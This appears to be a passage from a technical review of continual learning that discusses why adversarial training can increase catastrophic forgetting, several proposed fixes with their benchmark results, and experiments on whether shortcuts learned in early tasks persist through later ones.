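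CL-robust images could reduce forgetting by steering updates into flatter directions, regardless of which features the images contain. One could test this by training the same network on standard and on CL-robust images and measuring how far each update moves along the sharp directions of the old loss. If the difference in this movement explained the difference in forgetting, a developer could limit the movement directly, without changing the images.

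## Why can adversarial training make forgetting worse?

In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues added adversarial training to four replay methods, and all four forgot more of what they had learned about unattacked images. This is the opposite of what we would expect if robust features reduce forgetting, because adversarial training makes a network rely on features that resist perturbation.

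They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained an 18-layer network on them in order. They used perturbations of up to 8/255 in training and tested robustness with a 20-step PGD attack of the same size. They measured forgetting as the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over the earlier tasks. The table gives the class-incremental results. The three dark experience replay (DER) methods store the network's old outputs along with the images, and are unrelated to the method, also called DER, that expands a network's capacity.

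| Method | Buffer | Clean accuracy: ordinary → adversarial training (%) | Forgetting on clean images (%) | Robust accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 200 | 48.80 → 28.18 | 60.00 → 80.58 | 17.86 |
| Dark experience replay | 200 | 62.71 → 35.79 | 38.75 → 65.67 | 16.44 |
| Dark experience replay++ | 200 | 65.55 → 45.43 | 32.17 → 46.67 | 14.46 |
| Extended dark experience replay | 200 | 60.96 → 34.04 | 12.29 → 25.13 | 16.82 |
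| Replay | 5,120 | 83.34 → 61.88 | 15.35 → 37.72 | 27.28 |

When a network learned all ten classes together, adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, from 91.81% to 79.33%, but raised robust accuracy to 50.93%. The continual learners lost more clean accuracy and gained much less robustness.

The average accuracies include the newest two classes, so they obscure how little the adversarially trained network retained of the earlier ones. If both replay networks with the small buffer got 95% of the newest two classes right, their accuracy on the other eight was about 37% with ordinary training and 11% with adversarial training. The robust accuracy of 17.86% isn't evidence of much retention either, because a network trained adversarially with no buffer scored 15.65% after forgetting nearly everything except the last task.

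### Why one might expect a benefit

Robust features might be reusable. If the features a network learned for cats and dogs also work for horses, training on horses should change them less. Khan and colleagues' 2022 experiment gave this idea little support, since the network trained on robust images ended up performing worse than the one trained on ordinary photographs.

The other argument is that adversarial training may lead to a flatter minimum of the old task's loss, where changes to the weights do less damage. Let $w^*$ be the value of one weight after training on the old task, and let $d$ be the change that the new task makes to it. The old loss is then

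$$L(w^* + d) = L(w^*) + L'(w^*)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(w^*)\,d^2 + \dots$$

The slope $L'(w^*)$ is zero at a minimum. If the weight change $d$ is small, the later terms are negligible, so the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2} L''(w^*) d^2$, where $L''(w^*)$ is the curvature. A weight change of 0.2 raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.04 = 0.2$ if the curvature is 10, but by only 0.02 if the curvature is 1.

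The approximation fails if training stopped before reaching a minimum. A remaining slope of 0.5 would add or subtract 0.1 from the loss for the same weight change, which is five times the increase from curvature in the flatter case. The approximation also fails for large weight changes, because the curvature varies as the weights change. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of approximation with the measured rise in old-task loss and found that it worked best early in training on the new task. Even an accurate estimate of the loss doesn't determine how many images the network will misclassify, since a small rise can change the prediction for an image near a decision boundary without changing a confident prediction.

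It isn't obvious that adversarial training flattens the loss in this sense, because it trains a network to tolerate changes to its inputs, and forgetting comes from changes to its weights. The two kinds of change can sometimes have the same effect. If the first layer has weights $W$, an input change $\delta$ alters its output by $W\delta$, and a weight change $\Delta W$ alters it by $\Delta W x$. When these are equal, both changes affect the rest of the network in the same way, so a network that tolerates the first also tolerates the second. But this covers only certain changes to the first layer's weights, and an update for a new task may be nothing like them.

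Flatness also helps less than the one-weight example suggests, because real updates tend to line up with the sharply curved directions of the old loss, as Peng and colleagues found. They write the rise in old-task loss as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \alpha \times \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \times \bar{c},$$

where $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is the length of the update, $\bar{c}$ is the average curvature over all directions, and $\alpha$ measures how far the update lines up with the sharply curved ones. For a random update, $\alpha$ is about 1. Suppose a network has 1,000 directions, one with a curvature of 10 and the rest perfectly flat. The average curvature is 0.01, and a random update of length 0.2 costs 0.0002 on average. An update of the same length along the one sharp direction costs 0.2, a thousand times as much.

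In Peng and colleagues' experiments, nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, fell in the sharpest 0.06% of directions of the old task's loss. Some alignment remained even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. They attribute this to training on the old task, which leaves the weight matrices dominated by a few directions. As a result, the sharp directions of the old loss and the gradients of the new task both end up in the same small subspace.

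To reduce forgetting, adversarial training would therefore have to flatten the loss on old tasks along the particular directions in which new tasks push the weights. Mi and colleagues report accuracy and forgetting but not curvature, so we can't tell whether adversarial training failed to flatten the loss on old tasks or flattened it without reducing forgetting.

### Attacked images push old classes down

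Mi and colleagues explain the extra forgetting mainly through the network's outputs. A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. When it trains on an image of a new class with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for an old class's logit equals the probability the network gives that old class. Each training step therefore pushes the old class's logit down in proportion to that probability.

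Suppose a network has learned to recognize cats and is now learning to recognize dogs. If it gives a clean dog photo a 5% chance of being a cat, training pushes its "cat" score down with a strength of 0.05. An adversarial attack, which alters the photo to make the network misclassify it, might raise that chance to 60%. Training on the altered photo then pushes the "cat" score down twelve times as hard. The network learns to resist the attack partly by becoming less likely to predict "cat" for any image, which also makes it less accurate on real cats.

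Old images in the buffer work against this, but there are few of them. During the fifth task, the network trains on 10,000 new images, while a 200-image buffer holds about 25 for each old class.

Mi and colleagues found that attacked images produced larger gradients than clean ones throughout training, especially at the start of a task. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it separately, because their measurement combines the push on old classes with the pushes on the correct class and on the other new class. Some further support comes from FAT, a version of adversarial training that stops each attack as soon as it succeeds. FAT had 69.21% forgetting, compared with 80.58% for the standard version, though the FAT figure varied by about 9 points between runs.

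### Too few old examples

The small buffer can also distort the boundary between old and new classes. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning* (Kwon and Kim, 2023) showed this with a toy problem of two crescent-shaped groups of points. Kwon and Kim trained a tiny network with equal numbers of points from each group, and then with a ratio of one to nine.

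| Training data | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Ordinary | 100.0 | 43.6 |
| Balanced | Adversarial | 99.2 | 69.6 |
| One to nine | Ordinary | 100.0 | 46.2 |
| One to nine | Adversarial | 93.4 | 52.6 |

In the toy problem, the imbalance between the groups reduced clean accuracy only when adversarial training was added. Attacks move points from the larger group towards the smaller one, which has too few clean points to counterbalance them, so the boundary shifts into the smaller group's region. A continual learner's old classes are like the smaller group. However, the toy problem has no sequence of tasks, so it demonstrates the boundary shift but not forgetting itself.

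Adversarial training also needs more data than ordinary training (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*), so a small buffer is a bigger handicap. A robust network must also give the same answer throughout a region around each image, which may take up more of its capacity. The capacity explanation is speculative, and testing it would mean repeating the comparison with narrower and wider versions of the same network.

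In Mi and colleagues' experiments, a larger buffer did not shrink the extra forgetting that adversarial training causes, which suggests that the small buffer isn't the whole problem. Going from 200 to 5,120 stored images, about a tenth of the training set, greatly reduced forgetting for ordinary replay, both with and without adversarial training. But the difference between the two stayed at about 21 or 22 points, and it grew for the other three methods. These results may hide some of the benefit of a larger buffer, because forgetting with the small buffer was already so high that it had limited room to rise. Still, 5,120 images were clearly not enough to remove the extra forgetting.

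### When robustness is an illusion

Gradient obfuscation makes these experiments harder to interpret. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail on a network that isn't robust if the gradient is useless. An extreme case is a classifier that rounds its input to one decimal place and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD leaves an input of 0.56 unchanged, even though lowering it to 0.54 would change the answer.

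Researchers check for this by also testing with other kinds of attack. AutoAttack, for example, combines several attacks, including one that uses no gradients. If accuracy is far lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, the PGD figure overstates the model's robustness.

Mi and colleagues use the term "obfuscation" for a related problem during training. With few old images in the buffer, the network overfits them, and the attacks it generates on them point in unrepresentative directions, so training against those attacks gives little protection. They show that the gradients of a continually trained robust network differ from those of a jointly trained one, and differ less when the buffer is larger. This is weak evidence of obfuscation, because two networks trained on different data would have different gradients anyway. The standard check, a comparison with AutoAttack, suggests that PGD was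 working reasonably well, since the replay network scored 17.86% under PGD and 16.94% under AutoAttack.

Bai and colleagues' results look much more suspicious. Their adversarially trained network scored 36.83% on CIFAR-10 under PGD but 16.71% under AutoAttack, a stronger test, so it lost more than half of its apparent robustness.

### Calibrating the outputs and choosing what to store

Mi and colleagues propose two changes to adversarial training with replay. The first, logit calibration, reduces the push against old classes. Before computing the loss, it subtracts from each class's logit an amount

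$$v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of training images of class $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is an adjustable setting. Rare classes lose more. With 25 stored cats and 5,000 new dogs, and ignoring $\alpha_i$, the odds of "cat" against "dog" fall by a factor of 200. The attacked dog that looked 60% like a cat now counts as less than 1% cat, so it hardly pushes "cat" down. For a stored cat, the same adjustment makes "dog" seem more likely and so increases the push against "dog". Classes that haven't arrived yet get the average adjustment.

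The other change is in how the method chooses images for the buffer. During each ten-step training attack, it counts the steps at which the network misclassifies the image. It then fills the buffer at random from images misclassified at fewer than five steps. This leaves out fragile images close to the decision boundary, which a network with a small buffer might overfit. The selection adds almost no computation because training already generates the attacks.

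The following results are for Split-CIFAR10 in the class-incremental setting. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that trains the network on clean images and penalises it when its predictions differ on attacked versions of those images.

| Training | Buffer | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Forgetting, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 200 | 28.18 | 17.86 | 16.94 | 80.58 |
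| With both changes | 200 | 35.68 | 18.40 | 18.16 | 71.18 |
| TRADES | 200 | 22.42 | 15.72 | 15.53 | 77.25 |
| With both changes | 200 | 43.34 | 19.85 | 18.35 | 33.40 |
| Standard adversarial | 5,120 | 61.88 | 27.28 | 26.69 | 37.72 |
| With both changes | 5,120 | 64.34 | 31.31 | 30.49 | 23.64 |

On Split-CIFAR100 with 2,000 stored images, the two changes also raised clean accuracy under standard adversarial training from 18.77% to 31.93%, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 7.01% to 9.16%, and lowered forgetting from 65.06% to 40.50%.

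Most of the benefit comes from the calibration. Adding it alone to TRADES with the small buffer cut forgetting on clean images from 77.25% to 21.76%. Choosing the stored images by their robustness then added 1.2 points of robust accuracy, less than the variation between runs. Calibration corrects for rare classes in general, so it might reduce forgetting just as much in ordinary replay. If it did, its success with adversarial training wouldn't show that attacked images caused the forgetting. Testing this would require applying calibration to ordinary replay, but these comparisons include only adversarially trained networks.

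Part of the reported drop in forgetting on attacked images also comes from the modified network learning less robustness in the first place. For TRADES with the small buffer, forgetting fell from 64.95% to 30.78%. Since forgetting is the best accuracy minus the final accuracy, the unmodified network's best robust accuracy on the earlier tasks must have averaged at least 65%. Given the modified network's final score, its best robust accuracy on those tasks can't have averaged more than about 56%.

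In the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, a vision transformer improved even more than the original network, with AutoAttack accuracy rising from 17.71% to 30.24%. On the harder Split-Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 stored images, AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, going from 1.92% to 2.05%. The supplement also reports the same combination's clean accuracy as 47.70% in one table and 35.68% in another, without explaining the difference.

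Mi and colleagues tested the defence with an adaptive attack, one designed around the defence, but the result doesn't support the claim of robustness. When they added the calibration to AutoAttack, accuracy was 41.76%, compared with 18.35% under the unadapted version. The adaptive attack did much less damage than the ordinary one, so it failed as an attack, and they acknowledge that the calibration weakened it. RayS, an attack that uses no gradients, is more informative. With the small buffer, the share of successful defences against it rose from 7.55% to 17.49%, so the improvement appears to be real. But if that share means the same as robust accuracy, the unmodified network's AutoAttack score of 15.53% was about twice what it should have been.

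### Two earlier methods

Kwon and Kim's solution keeps attacks on new images away from the old classes. For each task, their method

1. trains a separate network from scratch on the new classes only, using adversarial training;
2. attacks that network to produce adversarial examples of the new classes, then deletes it;
3. trains the main network in the ordinary way on the new images, the adversarial examples and the buffer.

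The separate network has never seen a cat, so attacks on it can't deliberately make a dog look like one.

Bai and colleagues instead created extra training images near the boundary between old and new classes. They took images that the network got wrong under attack, blended one from an old class with one from a new class in nearly equal parts, and gave the blend a label mixed in the same proportions. They then trained the network on attacked versions of these blends along with the rest of the data.

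The CIFAR-10 results below are again for five tasks of two classes. Bai and colleagues built on iCaRL.

| Study and method | Buffer | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Kim: ordinary replay | 500 | 61.49 | 15.48 | – |
| Adversarial training | 500 | 58.18 | 16.68 | – |
| Attacks from a separate network | 500 | 62.76 | 23.43 | – |
| Bai and colleagues: iCaRL | 2,000 | 67.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
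| Adversarial training | 2,000 | 60.36 | 36.83 | 16.71 |
| Blended boundary images | 2,000 | 65.97 | 38.41 | 19.74 |

Neither study reports a forgetting score, but Kwon and Kim's method did better than adversarial training on the two oldest tasks and slightly worse on recent ones, which is consistent with less forgetting. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues' method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 9.99% to 11.21%, while clean accuracy fell from 46.67% to 45.16%.

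The robust accuracies are not comparable across the three studies, even though all used perturbations of 8/255. Kwon and Kim tested with only four PGD steps, while Mi and colleagues used 20. With a buffer of 200, ordinary replay had a robust accuracy of 13.15% in Kwon and Kim's test and 0.27% in Mi and colleagues', although its clean accuracy was almost the same in both. Ordinary replay includes no defence, so the weaker attack probably accounts for most of the difference. A stronger test is particularly important for Kwon and Kim's method, because its main network never trains against attacks computed on itself.

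The methods also differ in which old images they treat as useful. Mi and colleagues keep boundary images out of the buffer, while Bai and colleagues build new training images from them. When Bai and colleagues simply stored boundary images, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 16.71% to 10.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.99% to 6.51% on CIFAR-100. This suggests that it may be better to combine the two approaches by storing typical images and making blends from the fragile ones among them.

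### Protecting robustness without old data

Developers can't use replay if they can't keep old data. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, addressed this case by restricting the directions in which the weights can move. They found that training on new tasks easily erases robustness, and that combining existing continual learning methods and defences can seriously weaken continual learning.

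Gradient projection protects a network's outputs on old data. If $X$ contains the old inputs to a layer and $\Delta W$ is the change in its weights, the layer's output on those inputs does not change when $X\,\Delta W = 0$. The developer needs to store only the main directions of $X$, rather than the images, and removes any part of each new gradient that lies along them.

This protects clean accuracy but not robustness. Suppose a layer computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the old data always have $x_2 = 0$. Changing the layer to $2x_1 + 8x_2$ leaves every old output unchanged. But a perturbation of 0.2 in $x_2$, which used to change the output by 0.6, now changes it by 1.6.

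Ru and colleagues therefore add a second restriction, which keeps the output's sensitivity to the input unchanged. Their method, Double Gradient Projection, works as follows:

1. Train on the first task with a defence that makes the output less sensitive to small input changes, such as adversarial training.
2. Find the main directions of each layer's inputs on this task, and store them.
3. Do the same for the derivatives of those layer inputs with respect to the original image.
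4. On the next task, remove from every weight update the parts that lie along any stored direction, and repeat.

They report that this slowed the loss of robustness on four image benchmarks, including Split-CIFAR100 and Split-miniImageNet, even under strong attacks.

The exact version of step 3 takes too much computation, so in practice the method preserves only the sum of an output's sensitivities to all pixels. The output can still become less robust, because an attacker can choose the direction of each pixel's change separately. For example, sensitivities of 2 and 3 have the same sum as sensitivities of 10 and −5, but with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the attacker can move the output by 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Every added restriction also leaves less room to learn new tasks.

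Peng and colleagues also found that existing projection methods deal with the part of the harmful alignment that arises as signals pass forward through the network, but not the part that arises as gradients pass back. Adding a projection for the second part reduced forgetting by 8.1% and improved final performance by 5.9%.

Preserving an old network's behaviour can make later versions easier to attack. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tested adversarial examples computed on an early version of a network against later versions. Continual learning methods were highly vulnerable, partly because the versions were so similar, and defences based on adversarial training did not help enough. Anyone with an old version of a model could therefore use it to prepare attacks on the updated one.

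### AdvCL and language models

The lower forgetting and better robustness reported in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* come from a method called AdvCL. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on six text tasks in a row. These ranged from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines. The method perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and has three parts:

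- Smoothing attacks the embeddings of a quarter of each batch in one small step and trains the model to answer correctly anyway.
- Clipping penalises the model when its internal representations become too similar to the current task's average.
- Alignment shifts some of the new embeddings in the direction that makes their representations most like the previous task's average, and trains the model to answer correctly from there.

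Each performance figure below is a single average that combines accuracy on the four classification tasks with a word-overlap score on the two writing tasks. The figures for performance under attack are averages over five kinds of attack.

| Training | Clean performance | Forgetting, clean | Performance under attack | Forgetting under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 55.21 | 3.42 | 37.47 | 8.78 |
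| With smoothing | 55.90 | 2.70 | 43.23 | 4.04 |
| With clipping | 55.29 | 3.38 | 36.24 | 9.76 |
| With alignment | 55.36 | 2.20 | 39.33 | 5.14 |
| With all three | 56.64 | 1.50 | 44.22 | 2.76 |

The gains under attack are substantial, but the gains on clean data are small for a test with 200 examples per task, where a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

These numbers aren't comparable with the image results and don't contradict them. Forgetting was only 3.42 points to begin with, compared with 60 for replay on Split-CIFAR10. Each prompt's instructions state the task and the possible labels, which makes the problem more like task-incremental learning. Mi and colleagues found much less damage in that setting, where adversarial training raised the forgetting of ordinary replay from 5.00% to 10.23%. AdvCL also adds only a light use of attacked examples to ordinary training,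 while Mi and colleagues' standard version replaced every image with an attacked one.

Stronger attacks during training removed some of AdvCL's benefit. With smoothing alone, forgetting was 2.70 for one attack step, 3.56 for three and 3.93 for ten, and the last two were worse than with no smoothing. Forgetting did not rise steadily with perturbation size. It rose to 6.04 at a size of 0.15 and fell to 1.55 at 0.30, which may reflect noise as much as any real pattern.

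Four of the five test attacks also changed the embeddings directly, which a person typing text can't do. When Liu and colleagues converted embeddings perturbed by a one-step attack back to the nearest words, no words had changed. The fifth attack, which used synonyms and typing errors, is the closest to real misuse, so its separate score would be a better measure of robustness in practice than the average.

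### Must clean accuracy and robustness trade off?

Whether a network must trade accuracy for robustness depends on the data. It can have both if robust features alone identify every class. The conflict arises when non-robust features carry information that the robust ones lack.

In the two-coordinate example of robust and fragile features, the robust feature $x_1$ always equalled the label, so accuracy and robustness did not conflict. Suppose instead that $x_1$ has the wrong sign in 10% of cases, while the fragile feature $x_2$ is still 0.1 times the label. A classifier that uses $x_1$ gets 90% right, with or without perturbations of up to 0.2. To get 100% right on clean data, a classifier has to separate $x_2 = 0.1$ from $x_2 = -0.1$ when $x_1$ is the same. But a perturbation of 0.2 turns one into the other, so any such classifier gets everything wrong under attack, however it was trained.

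A continual learner may face such a conflict in its data, and it also loses accuracy because it learns in sequence. This additional loss is at least partly avoidable, since Mi and colleagues' changes raised clean and robust accuracy together. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that the two don't follow a simple trade-off in their experiments. On Split-CIFAR10, however, much of the loss remains. With 5,120 stored images and both of Mi and colleagues' changes to standard adversarial training, clean accuracy was still 19 points below that of ordinary replay, and the network misclassified more than two-thirds of attacked images.

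## Do shortcuts learned early persist through later tasks?

Adversarial training can leave a network relying on shortcuts, such as the colour of an object or a hospital's mark on an X-ray. If a network learns a shortcut in its first task, later data might correct it, or the methods that prevent forgetting might preserve it. In the clearest experiment so far, a shortcut from the first task still influenced a network after nine more tasks that did not contain the shortcut, especially when the training method put more weight on retaining old knowledge.

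### Squares and circles

*Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) illustrates local spurious features with a classifier that has to tell squares from circles. Colour is such a feature if it separates the shapes within each task but not when all the tasks are combined.

Suppose the first task has red squares and blue circles, and the second has the same numbers of blue squares and red circles. In the two tasks combined, half of the squares and half of the circles are red, so colour does not predict shape. The combined training data match the test data, and a network trained on both tasks at once would have to learn shape.

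A continual learner gets the tasks one at a time. It can score 100% on the first with the rule "red means square", which is right for only 50% of the full test set. On the second task it can reverse the rule, scoring 100% there and 0% on the first. The network never learned shape, so it had no knowledge of shape to lose, although the drop to 0% looks like catastrophic forgetting, and protecting its old weights would only have preserved the bad rule.

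In Lesort's definition, a feature $z$ is discriminative for a class $y$ in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if its correlation $c$ with that class is much stronger than with any other class $y'$:

$$c(\mathcal{D}, z, y) \gg c(\mathcal{D}, z, y') \quad \text{for every } y' \neq y.$$

The types of feature differ in which datasets meet this condition.

| Feature | Current task | All tasks together | Test data |
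|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local spurious | Yes | No | No |

All three look the same during training on the current task, so the learner can't tell them apart from that task's data alone.

To test whether local spurious features lower accuracy in practice, Lesort designed an experiment in which forgetting was impossible. He froze networks already trained on other images and trained only a final layer on five tasks with different classes. After each task, he also froze that task's part of the layer. The data were CIFAR-10 and collections of bird, flower and pet photographs.

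The classifiers did well when choosing among the classes of one task, but much worse when choosing among all classes. Choosing among all classes is harder in any case, so he compared them with a method that assigns each image to the class with the most similar average features. This method doesn't select features, and its accuracy fell much less. Correcting for differences in the size of the weights didn't close the gap. He concluded that the trained layers relied on features that distinguished classes only within a task.

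The gap could also arise even if each layer uses sensible features. A layer that has only compared cats with dogs has not been trained to give a ship a low "cat" score, so its scores may not be comparable with those from another task. The weights were frozen, so whichever explanation is right, a class-incremental learner can lose accuracy without forgetting anything. Replay helps with both problems because it lets the network compare old classes with new ones.

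### Coloured squares on photographs

Lesort also tested ordinary spurious features. He divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, with vehicles and horses in one and the remaining animals in the other. He then put a coloured 2×2-pixel square at a random position in the training images, using one colour for each group. The ten tasks used the same photographs but new colours each time, and the test images had no squares.

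When every training image had a square, a network trained on one task was almost perfect on images with squares but close to chance on images without them. Over the ten tasks, networks sometimes found a good solution but soon lost it. Average accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with 96.73% for a network trained without squares.

He then adapted five methods from research on out-of-distribution generalisation, which aims for good performance on data unlike the training data. These methods normally train on several environments at once, such as images from several hospitals, and favour features that predict the label in all of them. A continual learner doesn't have them all at once, so he added a buffer of 100 images per class to represent the earlier environments.

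With a square in every image, GroupDRO, spectral decoupling and IB-ERM did better than ordinary replay and fine-tuning. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the group where the network does worst, while spectral decoupling encourages a network to use additional features even when a few are enough to fit the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and its variant IB-IRM did poorly. Results varied considerably between runs, and none of the methods came close to the accuracy achieved without squares.

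When 75% or fewer of the images had squares, ordinary replay and plain fine-tuning did best. This makes sense, because every task included images without squares, and a network has to use the content of the photograph to classify those. The comparison may be a little unfair to the out-of-distribution methods, since Lesort chose their settings in a test where all environments were available together.

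Starting from a network trained on CIFAR-100 largely solved the problem, because such a network already ignores small coloured squares. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to make it use more features, didn't help. Lesort cautions that a pretrained network helps only when the shortcut is noise, not a useful feature for other classes.

### Correction or protection

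Later tasks can correct a shortcut if they include examples where it fails. If the first task has only red cars and white bikes, and the next has cars and bikes of all colours, a rule based on colour will produce errors, and training will tend to weaken it. But a network shouldn't drop every feature that disappears from the data. A sign of a rare disease may be absent from one month's scans and still be essential in the next.

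Methods that prevent forgetting can hinder this correction. In EWC, a weight that detects a shortcut can have a large importance $F_i$ because the shortcut helped on the old task. Suppose removing the shortcut means changing such a weight from 1 to 0. With $F_i = 10$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 1^2 = 5$, so removing the shortcut lowers the total loss only if it reduces the loss on the new data by more than 5. With $F_i = 0.1$, the penalty would be only 0.05. Replay can cause the same problem if most of the stored images contain the shortcut.

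Standard measures of forgetting can also penalise a network for abandoning a shortcut. If the old test images contain the shortcut, the network may score worse on them even though it has improved for practical purposes. Lesort argues that the loss on old tasks may have to rise for a while before a network can reach a more general solution.

Salman, Jain and colleagues studied a simpler case in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022): training a network on one dataset and then fine-tuning it on another. According to *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* by Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), they found that a bias from the first dataset can survive even if the second is free of it. Lee and colleagues then tested whether this also happens in continual learning.

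### Nine balanced tasks later

In their main dataset, Lee and colleagues divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and used colour as the shortcut. In the most biased tasks, half of the classes had 99% of their training images in colour, and the other half had 99% in greyscale. In a balanced task, every class had equal numbers of colour and greyscale images. To measure reliance on colour, Lee and colleagues took the test images that a network classified correctly, switched each between colour and greyscale, and counted how many the network then got wrong.

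The first experiment used two tasks, of which only the first was biased. Even with plain fine-tuning, the network relied more on colour in the second task than it did when the first task was balanced. Continual learning methods mostly increased this reliance, especially when their settings favoured stability over plasticity. The pattern was similar for a shortcut in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons have a watermark and networks tend to label other watermarked images as cartons.

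The result was different for photographs of faces, where the network classified people as young or not and gender was the shortcut. With plain fine-tuning, a biased first task had no visible effect on the second. Whether a shortcut persists therefore depends on the shortcut as well as the training method.

Lee and colleagues then trained networks on a sequence of ten tasks. Networks for which only the first task was biased still relied more on colour in the tenth task than networks trained without the early bias, even though the other nine tasks were balanced. The difference was largest when the settings favoured stability. Accuracy on the tenth task was about the same with and without the early bias, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the greater reliance on colour.

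In balanced data, colour doesn't help the network classify the new images, but training on this data may not remove colour from the features that the network already computes. The network's internal responses support this explanation. After training with EWC, they differed more between colour and greyscale images when the first task was strongly biased and the penalty on changing weights was high.

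Networks also began to rely on colour in the first task when only the second task was biased. This effect was strongest with plain fine-tuning, and freezing the network largely prevented it. Stronger protection against forgetting therefore limits the damage from new shortcuts but makes old ones harder to remove. For the watermark, bias in the second task made almost no difference to the first task, possibly because the network already assigned many altered images to the newer classes.

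In a sequence of five tasks, a network relied more on colour in the last task when more of the earlier tasks were biased. Networks could also accumulate different shortcuts. After one task biased by gender and another by smiling, a network showed both biases in a third task that was balanced for both.

Label errors, though not shortcuts, can have a similar lasting effect. *ErrorEraser* (2025) reports that label errors in only the first task made a network worse at learning a second task with correct labels.

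### Retraining the last layer

Lee and colleagues' solution, group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS), stores equal numbers of images for each combination of class and shortcut, such as cats in colour and cats in greyscale. After the last task, it retrains only the network's final layer on these images. The results below are for ten tasks with randomly chosen levels of colour bias. BGS and replay each stored 2,000 images. LwF (learning without forgetting) is a distillation method.

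| Method | Accuracy: without → with BGS (%) | Errors after switching colour: without → with BGS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.49 → 47.44 | 51.96 → 30.42 |
| EWC | 35.57 → 49.30 | 46.65 → 28.49 |
| LwF | 59.61 → 66.88 | 28.00 → 16.82 |
| Replay | 60.75 → 65.00 | 25.47 → 17.62 |

Some of this improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than less reliance on colour. A network that guessed at random among ten classes would get 90% of the switched images wrong even if it ignored colour. A network with fewer lucky guesses among its correct answers will therefore do better on this test, whether or not it is less biased. This matters most for fine-tuning and EWC, where accuracy rose by 28 and 14 points.

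The results on face photographs don't have this problem, because accuracy didn't rise. With replay and 640 stored images, BGS reduced the average accuracy gap between men and women from 37.50 to 30.49 points, while accuracy fell from 81.00% to 79.98%. Combining EWC with GroupDRO reduced the gap to 21.79 points, but accuracy fell further, to 75.32%.

BGS needs labels for the shortcut, so a developer has to know what the shortcut is. It also leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the network's internal features may still be biased, and if so, training on another task could bring the shortcut back.

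### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency to stick with a familiar method when a better one is available. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025) proposed the Einstellung Rigidity Index to detect something similar in neural networks. However, the experiment tests whether earlier training makes a network more likely to rely on a new shortcut, not whether an old shortcut persists.

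In the first phase, an 18-layer network learned eight superclasses (groups of related classes) of CIFAR-100, without any shortcut in the images. In the second phase, it learned four new superclasses. In two of these, every image had a magenta patch of 4×4 pixels in the top left corner. For comparison, a "scratch" network learned only the second-phase superclasses.

The index has three parts, all calculated on the two superclasses with the patch.

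- Adaptation delay is $E_{CL} - E_S$, where $E$ is the number of passes through the new data that a network needs to reach 60% accuracy. It is negative if the continual learner ($CL$) gets there before the scratch network ($S$).
- Performance deficit is $A_S - A_{CL}$, the difference in final accuracy on images with the patch. It is positive if the continual learner does worse.
- Relative reliance is $\Delta_{CL} - \Delta_S$, where $\Delta$ is a network's accuracy with the patch minus its accuracy when a black square covers the patch. If the patch helps the scratch network, a positive value means that the continual learner depends on it more.

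The results didn't fit the warning pattern, in which a continual learner learns much faster, ends up at least as accurate, and depends more on the patch.

| Network | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch covered | Performance deficit | Relative reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.628 | 0.608 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.028 | −0.115 |
| EWC | 0.606 | 0.691 | 0.022 | −0.105 |
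| Dark experience replay++ | 0.601 | 0.676 | 0.027 | −0.095 |
| Gradient projection memory | 0.602 | 0.694 | 0.026 | −0.112 |
| Deep generative replay | 0.381 | 0.502 | 0.247 | −0.141 |

For EWC, $\Delta$ is $0.606 - 0.691 = -0.085$, and for the scratch network it is $0.628 - 0.608 = 0.020$. Subtracting the second from the first gives a relative reliance of −0.105. Covering the patch improved the accuracy of every continual learner, so they weren't using it as a shortcut. The scratch network may not have used it either, because its masked accuracy varied by 0.033 over four runs, which is more than the difference of 0.020.

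Most continual learners reached 60% accuracy sooner than the scratch network, but generative replay didn't reach it within 50 passes. The choice of threshold affected whether learners were faster or slower than the scratch network, and by how much. Fine-tuning finished at 60.0% on average, so small random differences could decide whether a run reached 60%.

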